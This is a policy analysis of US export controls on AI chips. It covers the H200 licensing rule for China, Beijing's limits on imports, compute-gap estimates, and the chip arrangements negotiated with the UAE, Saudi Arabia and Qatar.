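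A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within both limits, while AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, is just under the TPP limit. The bandwidth limit closes the gap that the H20 had exposed, but it is so high that it blocks only chips much better than the H20. Both limits are fixed, so unless BIS raises them, the chips it may approve will fall further behind the American frontier every year. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Washington never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell, the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

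Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The limit is calculated in TPP rather than units, but for a single chip model the result is the same. If American customers have received two million H200s, up to one million may be exported to China. The count runs from the first American sale to the date of the application, so an old chip has a large allowance even after American buyers have moved on to newer ones. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and therefore no allowance.

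The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity from similar or newer chips for American users. These requirements address the argument about scarcity. How strict they are in practice depends on the evidence BIS demands, since an outsider can't easily tell what a TSMC production line would otherwise have made.

An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export. It must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a sample from each batch. Testing protects against mislabelled or secretly upgraded chips, but it can't show what happens to the chips in China.

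BIS relies mostly on the buyer to control who uses the chips. The application must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, secure its building and keep military and blacklisted users from reaching the chips over a network. It must also list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing may not give the parameters of a model trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name. Read literally, this rule would stop Alibaba from training a model on H200s and publishing it for anyone to download, as Chinese companies often do with their models. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a published model doesn't include a record of the chips used to train it.

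The rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips sent directly from Taiwan, or to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial. An H200 bound for China therefore travels from TSMC's factory to the United States for testing, and then to China.

US customs collects a 25% tariff on the chip when it enters the country, before it is exported to China. The tariff is separate from the BIS rule, which imposes no charge, though the press has often described the two as one deal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is a likely reason for collecting the duty on import. The tariff gives the Treasury a financial interest in the sales but does not make the chip less useful to a Chinese laboratory. At the full rate, chips worth $2.4 billion would bring in $600 million.

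### What happened to the H200s

Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in December 2025 to ask how many H200s they needed and what for. One proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each order. Meanwhile, BIS began working on the licences. Kessler pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy H200s, but none had received any.

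In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries remained negligible while the number of licensed buyers grew. ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, found that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. For most of the chips, that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

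Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November, according to a Reuters report published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The report also cites an earlier article in The Information, a technology publication, which said Chinese officials had set a limit of fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training only. For running models, the officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors.

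| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for which companies sought US licences | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Chips that BIS approved | over 879,000 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | CNA |
| Reported Chinese limit on H200 purchases | under 200,000 | CNA |
| H200s that each of several large internet companies obtained | about 10,000 | CNA |

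Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the H200. The sales made up about 2% of the quarter's total revenue of $115.8 billion.

The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, or $900,000, on China's unofficial market in late October, about three times its price a year earlier. At the earlier price, each chip and its share of the server cost less than $40,000, so $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. That fits well with several companies receiving 10,000 each but leaves most of the stockpile unexplained. The stockpile figure is less certain than the revenue figure, since Reuters's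 two sources may have overstated it, though Nvidia may also not have counted those chips as sales yet or may have counted them in another quarter.

Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain the halt, but Huang, the loudest advocate of the sales, had also resigned the week before amid a scandal that drew attention to chip smuggling, and Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security. Huang returned after 11 days. American policy still allowed Nvidia to ship the H20 and the H200 to vetted Chinese companies in mid-November, as The Indian Express noted.

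### Dependence needs the buyer's government

Chinese developers want to keep using American chips. They sought licences for millions of H200s, and some paid triple the old price for smuggled ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the export rules. At list price, those orders are worth more than $35 billion, about fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter. If the cards arrive, they will do more to keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software than the H200 has.

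But the Chinese government could overrule the companies, and selling older chips can make China dependent only if that government lets the chips in. American officials said openly that they wanted China to rely on American technology, so Beijing had every reason to notice the purpose of the sales. Chinese officials worried that imports would slow their own chip industry, which is much the same prediction. Their refusal to let the chips in is decent evidence that the prediction is right, but the policy can't work while they keep refusing.

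The exceptions Beijing made also weaken the argument. By admitting H200s for training and steering other work to Chinese chips, Beijing got help where its own chips are weakest and kept a market for Huawei where Chinese chips are good enough. This is close to the opposite of what Washington wanted, because the imported chips went to the use that worries American officials most and did little to hold back Chinese suppliers.

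Supporters of the sales can reply that Washington offered them too late. Beijing let in almost $18 billion of H20s before April 2025. It restricted the imports only after the United States had cut off the H20 and then restored it three months later at a price. A government that has just seen this will hesitate to let its companies depend on the next American chip. That fits the theory of coercion discussed earlier, in which a buyer's government accepts dependence only if it trusts the seller not to exploit it. The timing fits too. But Chinese chips were also improving over the same months, so Beijing might have restricted the imports anyway, and one case isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

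Because Huawei can't fill the gap, Beijing's refusal to admit H200s deprives Chinese companies of most of the computing power that the chips left in Hong Kong would have provided. The rise in black-market prices gives some idea of how much these companies wanted the chips. Beijing has accepted this loss for now, but American licences let it admit chips in a year when its developers are falling behind and refuse them when Huawei needs customers. Nvidia's halt takes away some of that freedom, but it may not affect chips already in Hong Kong.

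### How large the gap is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. The gap is wider between the largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counted China's AI chip supply by source in the spring of 2026. It measured the chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on arithmetic speed that doesn't account for memory or software.

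| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million chips inside China, or 9% of a world total of 20 million, close to Epoch's 10%. Including rented chips raises the total to about 2.8 million, or 14%. A second ChinaTalk article also estimated about 2.8 million, based on the computing that Chinese models need. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese official's statement that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million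 chips estimated to be inside China.

The estimates agree reasonably well on chips within China's borders, but much less on how many are rented or smuggled. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts rented chips at 24% of China's AI compute, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 36%. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at 660,000, almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's estimate.

All these totals quickly become outdated. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google's own AI chips with the computing power of two million H100s, more than three times the 600,000 in the whole Hong Kong stockpile.

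The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Researchers in both countries put the American lead in models at roughly six months, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. By a crude measure, China is a little over two years behind in compute, since that is how long sevenfold growth takes at 2.5 times a year. If compute alone decided how good a model is, the American lead in models ought to be longer.

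Three things could explain the difference. A follower can learn from published research and from the leader's products, so it needs less compute to reach a given level than the leader did. American companies spend much of their compute on serving customers, and a Chinese laboratory can catch up in model quality without matching that use. Chinese firms have also worked hard to use compute efficiently because they were short of chips. Compute still matters, but a country can lose a lot of it and fall only slightly behind, at least by the measures researchers use to compare models.

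### How much of the gap the controls explain

While American rules were clearly the tighter limit, Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on the H20. At a little under $40,000 each, the same money would have bought about 480,000 full-strength Hopper chips, with more than twice the total arithmetic power of the H20s. By this rough calculation, the October 2023 ceiling deprived them of the equivalent of about 260,000 H100s, or a seventh of the computing power China now has at home. The estimate is probably too low, because companies free to buy better chips would have spent more, but it also ignores the H20's fast memory, which partly offset the loss.

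More American licences for the H200 would have made little difference in 2026, because Beijing's reported limit of 200,000 chips was far below the number BIS had approved. The licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. If all of them had reached China, the ratio of chips in the United States to chips in China would have fallen from about eight to one to less than three to one, on ChinaTalk's totals. But companies that expect rationing ask for more than they need. Washington was still withholding the Blackwell and Rubin chips, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether Beijing would have admitted those.

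Some of the six-month gap may also be due to China spending less on closing it. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They therefore could not have matched American spending even in an open market. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, names capital alongside compute as a constraint on Chinese developers. He also argues that Beijing cares more about efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical industry than about building the most capable model. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, likewise cites export limits and tighter financing.

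The controls have clearly reduced China's compute, and the H20 provides a conservative lower bound for part of that reduction. There is no comparable figure for the effect on Chinese models, because nobody can observe how they would have developed with free access to American chips, and because China has made up part of the loss by smuggling and renting those chips.

The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence of the controls' effect. Foreign data centres that already lease large amounts of Nvidia computing to Chinese companies have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or drop those customers. If rented chips do supply a quarter of China's AI compute, China could lose most of that quarter within months, while its companies' finances and Beijing's priorities stay much the same. A wider gap between American and Chinese models released later in 2027 would then be hard to explain by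 anything but the lost compute, unless smuggled chips or the H200s in Hong Kong replace it first.

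## How the Gulf states obtain American chips

The United States will sell the Gulf states chips that it refuses to sell to China, but each Gulf government has had to negotiate for them. Until July 2026, buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all needed a US licence for advanced AI chips. The UAE's government and two Emirati companies can now import them without one, but buyers in the other two countries still have to apply.

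### What the Gulf states offer

The Gulf states have plenty of the money, land and electricity that large data centres need. Their governments have also promised to spend heavily in the United States. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion, and Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion in November 2025, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). Qatar agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership that the US government values at $1.2 trillion or more.

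These totals are hard to take literally. Qatar's economy produces a little over $200 billion a year, so $1.2 trillion is more than five years of its output. The American figure also covers more than investment, and Washington hasn't published a breakdown. The pledges may still help in bargaining, because a government that needs its licences renewed has a reason to keep sending some of the money.

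The US government also wants Gulf AI companies to avoid Chinese equipment. G42, the UAE's main AI company, promised to cut its ties to Huawei, and Humain, its state-backed Saudi counterpart, has publicly vowed not to buy from Huawei. Qatar and the UAE both joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, in January 2026. In November 2026 Qatar took part in the initiative's San Francisco Declaration. Its commerce ministry said the declaration calls for closer cooperation to protect sensitive technologies, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*. A general pledge like this is weaker than a licence condition, because a company that breaks a condition can lose its chips.

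The UAE has also given military help. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Emirati forces struck Iran from the air dozens of times in 2026 and shot down hundreds of missiles, and that the country helped keep oil flowing through the Strait of Hormuz.

### The licence requirement and Microsoft's investment in G42

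The licence requirement for the Gulf took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS had announced the requirement a month earlier, when it extended the chip controls beyond China because it feared that chips would reach China through other countries.

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and its subsidiaries' projects include spacecraft and a national genomics project. The company's Chinese connections complicated sales of American chips to it. Around 2024 it told American lawmakers it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies. Its promise to divest from Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 that year, according to a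 Bloomberg report carried in NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

G42 probably lost little computing power by dropping Huawei, which has never had enough good AI chips even for Chinese customers. But the promise didn't get G42 American chips of its own until November 2025. Before then, BIS had approved only American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in the UAE, and Smith said Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions". An American operator is easier to hold to such conditions because its executives and most of its assets are within reach of US courts.

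### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration tried to replace this case-by-case bargaining with one scheme for the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to spread AI to users who raised no security concern while keeping the technology from strategic competitors, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier describes it. It sorted countries into three tiers:

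- Eighteen close partners, such as Britain and Japan, could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, could expect approval for their licences up to a national cap.
- China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal.

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A company that met strict security standards could qualify for a separate allowance as a "validated end user". The White House put that allowance at up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years for a company headquartered in a middle-tier country. G42 or Humain might therefore have obtained many chips under the scheme, but only by meeting published rules that applied to everyone in the tier.

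Chip companies and several friendly governments protested against the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, but it never wrote one. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

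For eighteen months, American regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced only for certain country groups and for companies with Chinese headquarters. Morrison Foerster note that companies could not be sure which other parts of the rule still applied. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026 and states that BIS had never enforced the scheme. The repeal removed the country tiers, the validated end-user programme for data centres and a control on the parameters of advanced AI models.

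The 2023 licence requirement covered country group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar therefore still needed licences throughout this period, as did every buyer in the UAE until July 2026. Gulf buyers no longer faced a national cap, but they had also lost the published route to a larger allowance, so the number of chips a company could get now depended on what its government could negotiate.

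### The agreements of May 2025 and the first approvals

President Trump visited all three Gulf states in the week that his administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule. On 15 May 2025, the US and UAE governments agreed a framework for technology cooperation that included a planned 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The first data centre was to use 1 gigawatt, enough to run about 500,000 Blackwell chips at roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment.

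The best-known project in Abu Dhabi is Stargate UAE, a ten-square-mile site that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In Saudi Arabia, Humain planned a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and signed infrastructure deals with Amazon, AMD and Cisco.

None of these agreements was a licence, and American and Gulf officials negotiated for another six months, partly over the risk that China would benefit. On 19 November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

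These approvals were substantial but covered only a small part of the plans. Each company could buy 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100s, because a GB300 does about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. That is well above the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole Gulf state under ordinary licences, though far below the allowance for a validated company. But 35,000 GB300s need only about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. The xAI data centre would have room for about 250,000 GB300s.

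The Commerce Department described the conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". People familiar with the agreements told Bloomberg that the deals included terms to keep the technology from foreign adversaries, but declined to give details. Outsiders therefore have no good way to judge how strict the approvals were.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

BIS gave the UAE much better terms in July 2026. In the Federal Register document *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, it moved the country from group D:4 to A:5 and removed it from D:3, a group for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Exporters to A:5 countries can use the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception to ship many sensitive goods without an individual licence. For the UAE, the exception covers some military and space equipment, but only for approved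 recipients.

For AI chips, BIS exempted only the recipients on a list:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Other goods under STA? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing division | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
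| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| All other companies | No | No | Not applicable |

The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, which matters in a country where the state owns much of the economy. Both the company that takes delivery and every end user must be on the list, so G42 can't use its exemption to import chips for an unlisted firm. Approved recipients remain subject to BIS's other controls on particular users and uses. Since November 2026 these have included the rule on renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

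The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. The 2025 approval allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, but while its exemption lasts, G42 can import as many chips as it can afford and Nvidia will supply.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. That should be much faster than an ordinary licence application, which can take months. The process also leaves out the Energy Department and the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's absence could affect decisions because it and BIS have judged Chinese buyers differently.

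### Why the UAE got better terms

BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's military and commercial ties to the United States. It cited the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that a BIS export control officer stationed in the country watches for smuggling.

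The war seems to have made the difference for the UAE. Emirati officials had been lobbying for chips since the second half of the Biden administration. After the war began, they again asked the White House for a better country group, and people familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal that the White House was more receptive this time. The officials also pointed to India, which had gained better trade treatment after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington considers similar treatment for other countries.

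The gain in alignment (A in the earlier inequality) probably helped the UAE more than the fear of losing a sale to China (D). The UAE's terms improved after it fought alongside the United States, and there is no sign that China had made a better offer in the meantime. Saudi Arabia had also pledged vast investment and renounced Huawei, yet it remains in Country Group D:4. However, the UAE may not have fought in exchange for chips. Its officials at first lobbied against the war and changed their position after Iranian drones attacked their country, so they had strong reasons of their own to fight.

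Critics suspect a financial motive. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and Kessler told Congress that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or the company's executives. The investment came eighteen months before the rule, and the war is enough to explain the rule's timing, but the money could still have contributed.

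### The demand that G42 become American

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for only 270 days. In its introduction to the rule, the bureau says that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply again to keep their approved status. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives the deadline as 10 April instead.

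The binding part of the rule differs slightly from the introduction. It does not mention the companies' nationality, and the authorisation expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On that wording, even if G42 had become an American company, it would need BIS to act before the deadline to keep the authorisation.

BIS has not defined what would make G42 a US company. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, found that American export control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 could register in an American state, sell a majority of its shares to American investors, or put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan a company mostly owned by US investors, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg reported in September 2026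 that G42 had held exploratory talks about a majority sale. G42 has said only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all applicable requirements.

American ownership would damage part of G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments and critical industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising them legal and political control over the computing they rent. US authorities with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" G42's offer of data centres beyond the reach of US law.

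The deadline lets Washington withdraw if chips leak to China, and it gives American officials something to bargain with in April. The Trump administration has taken stakes in important companies before, including Intel, so it may want one in G42. The UAE also has some leverage. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and would lose money if its chip supply stopped, and the UAE has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

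A short exemption with an undefined condition makes American supply less dependable for the UAE. The buyer can't tell what is being demanded, which is the opposite of the credible limit on demands discussed earlier. G42 has reason to import as many chips as possible before April, because the expiry would stop new deliveries but would not by itself switch off chips already in its data centres.

BIS kept these arrangements when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight wrote on 1 December that the rules require a licence for the UAE, except for transactions that involve only preapproved recipients.

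### Qatar's agreement of November 2026

Qatar negotiated the largest number of chips that Washington has announced for a Gulf state. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the state-owned AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

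American companies may not own the buildings that house those 200,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the data centres as American-owned, but the Commerce Department describes them as "operated by U.S. companies", which could include data centres leased from a Qatari owner. Either way, two-thirds of the total will be under American management, in line with Washington's earlier preference for licensing Microsoft before G42.

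The security terms cover physical access to the chips, access over a network and checks on customers. BIS will monitor compliance, but the Commerce Department has not published the detailed terms. The department has only agreed to authorise the exports, and suppliers still need licences before they can ship because Qatar remains in Country Group D:4.

The Wall Street Journal compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 that Washington approved for each of Qatar's neighbours in 2025. That comparison is out of date for the UAE, whose approved buyers have had no numerical limit since July 2026. It also leaves out differences between chips. The Commerce Department measured the 2025 approvals in GB300s but did not specify a model for Qatar, and by 2028 an advanced chip will probably be much faster than a GB300.

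The reported prices are also hard to compare. The Commerce Department values the Qatari exports at "tens of billions of dollars", or at least $67,000 a chip if Qatar takes all 300,000. Observer put the 2025 approvals at an estimated $1 billion. If that covers both companies, it comes to about $14,000 a chip, barely more than Chinese buyers paid for the far weaker H20. The Qatari figure may include servers and newer chips, but the 2025 estimate is almost certainly too low.

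Qatar signed two other documents in Washington that month. The minister of state for foreign trade, Ahmed bin Mohammed Al-Sayed, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an AI partnership that covers semiconductors and mutual investment. Al-Sayed also signed a memorandum on critical minerals, the raw materials for electronics and other advanced manufacturing. The Qatari state news agency reported no financial commitments, project sites or timetables for either document.

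### Saudi Arabia's position

Saudi Arabia has neither the UAE's exemption nor a multi-year allowance like Qatar's. When the Wall Street Journal compared the three states on 1 December 2026, it still listed Saudi Arabia as approved for 35,000 chips, the previous year's figure. Both Humain and American companies need American approval to bring chips into the kingdom.

In October 2026 Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia to add 84 megawatts of AI computing, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports plans for about 27,000 processors, including 6,000 due from the last quarter of 2026. The total is below the 35,000 approved in 2025, but Washington set that allowance in GB300 equivalents, so newer chips would use it up faster.

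Humain can draw on a rich new shareholder, the Saudi state oil company Aramco, which completed a $2.6 billion purchase of a 49% stake around the start of November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). That price values Humain at about $5.3 billion, which is small compared with its plans. A 500-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia chips would cost several times as much, so Humain depends on large customers and outside finance as well as on American licences.

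### Chips approved and chips installed

The table gives the terms as they stood in early December 2026.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 in 2025; no numerical limit for approved recipients since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Up to 300,000 through 2028, subject to licences |
| Recipients | Government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | Humain | QAI (100,000) and American operators (200,000) |
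| Data centres | G42 and American companies | Humain, partly for American customers | QAI and American operators; ownership not specified |
| Conditions | Approved end users only; G42 and Core42 must become US companies or reapply by 6 April 2027 | Security and reporting requirements, mostly unpublished | Controls on physical and remote access, and customer checks |
| Promised investment or partnership | $1.4 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.2 trillion, including investment |
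| Sources | Federal Register; U.S. Department of Commerce; Hindustan Times | U.S. Department of Commerce; Observer; The National | U.S. Department of Commerce |

There appears to be no public count of the chips running in any of the three states. The best figure is more than a year old. Smith said in November 2025 that Microsoft had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before Hopper. Measured by TPP, that equals about 6,800 H100s, less than a tenth of what Washington approved for G42 later that month. Stargate UAE was due to open in 2026, but its developers have announced its size in gigawatts and square miles, which don't show how many chips are working.

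Installation lags behind approval because the buyer needs a finished building, a power supply and security arrangements that satisfy BIS, and must compete with American developers for Nvidia's output. Qatar's allowance runs to the end of 2028, so most of its chips may not arrive for a year or two.

Deliveries to the UAE may also become harder to track. BIS used to learn from each chip licence application who wanted the chips and how many, but it no longer receives applications for sales to approved buyers in the UAE. It expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods.

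## Arguments for and against large data centres in the Gulf

Washington has approved far fewer chips than the Gulf states plan to install, so most decisions about building there are still to come. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 more in planning, according to figures from the property consultancy JLL reported by EnterpriseAM. Some of that capacity will serve ordinary cloud computing rather than AI. Supporters of equipping these data centres with American chips make several claims, some much better supported than others.

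### American technology or Huawei's

The Trump administration's main argument is that other countries will build AI industries with or without American technology, so the United States should be the one to supply it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the whole American "stack", from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan warns that countries that can't buy it will turn to America's rivals.

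In the same month, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for a particular country or region. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but exporters still need any licence the chip rules require. A package ties the buyer down more than chips alone, which a ministry can replace with another maker's at the next upgrade. If the ministry runs its tax office on an American model in an American cloud, it has to replace every layer to switch suppliers.

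Critics reply that Huawei has very little to sell. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that five months later the Saudi company Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. That is three times Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's output for 2025. Given those numbers, Washington had little reason to fear losing the Gulf's big data centres to Huawei, and it could probably have insisted on stricter terms.

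But Chinese companies can compete in the Gulf without exporting many chips. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, the political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM. Chinese companies also publish models that anyone can run, including on Nvidia chips, so a data centre full of American chips could end up running Chinese models. The American AI Exports Program tries to prevent this by selling the layers together, but a customer that owns the chips can install any model. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, lists open-source models among the things that will make the Gulf more autonomous.

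The argument about Huawei is stronger as a reason to sign up customers early, before Chinese factories have chips to spare. The benefit of doing so depends on how soon those factories produce a surplus.

### Electricity, money and scarce chips

Developers in the United States are finding it harder to get permission to build data centres. About three-quarters of voters in the November 2026 elections opposed a new one in their community, according to an Associated Press poll reported in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to figures from the election research organisation Ballotpedia cited in IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). The Gulf governments face no such votes, and they have energy and capital. Soliman argues that their data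 centres will also serve regions that computing based in the United States can't reach.

The objection is that every chip in Abu Dhabi is a chip that an American developer doesn't have. Whether that is true depends on which resource runs out first:

working chips at home = the smaller of (chips delivered) and (chips that available power can run)

If American companies could get a million chips in a year but had powered buildings for only 900,000, exporting the other 100,000 would not reduce the number they could use. If they had power for 1.2 million, they could have used every exported chip.

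There is evidence for both shortages. Nvidia's production was so tight at the end of 2025 that making more H200s for China would have left fewer of its newer chips for American customers. Opposition to data centres mainly threatens sites that developers have not yet started, so it will probably limit the use of chips more later in the decade than in 2027. An American company short of power at home could also build in Canada or the Nordic countries, where the risk of attack is lower than in the Gulf.

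### Qatar's order as a share of American capacity

The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed in November to authorise up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028. It did not name a model, but if all 300,000 were GB300s, at the two kilowatts each assumed earlier, they would need 600 megawatts. Humain's latest plan, for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts, implies 3.1 kilowatts each, which would raise Qatar's total to about 930 megawatts. Either total would be a large part of the Middle East's current data-centre capacity.

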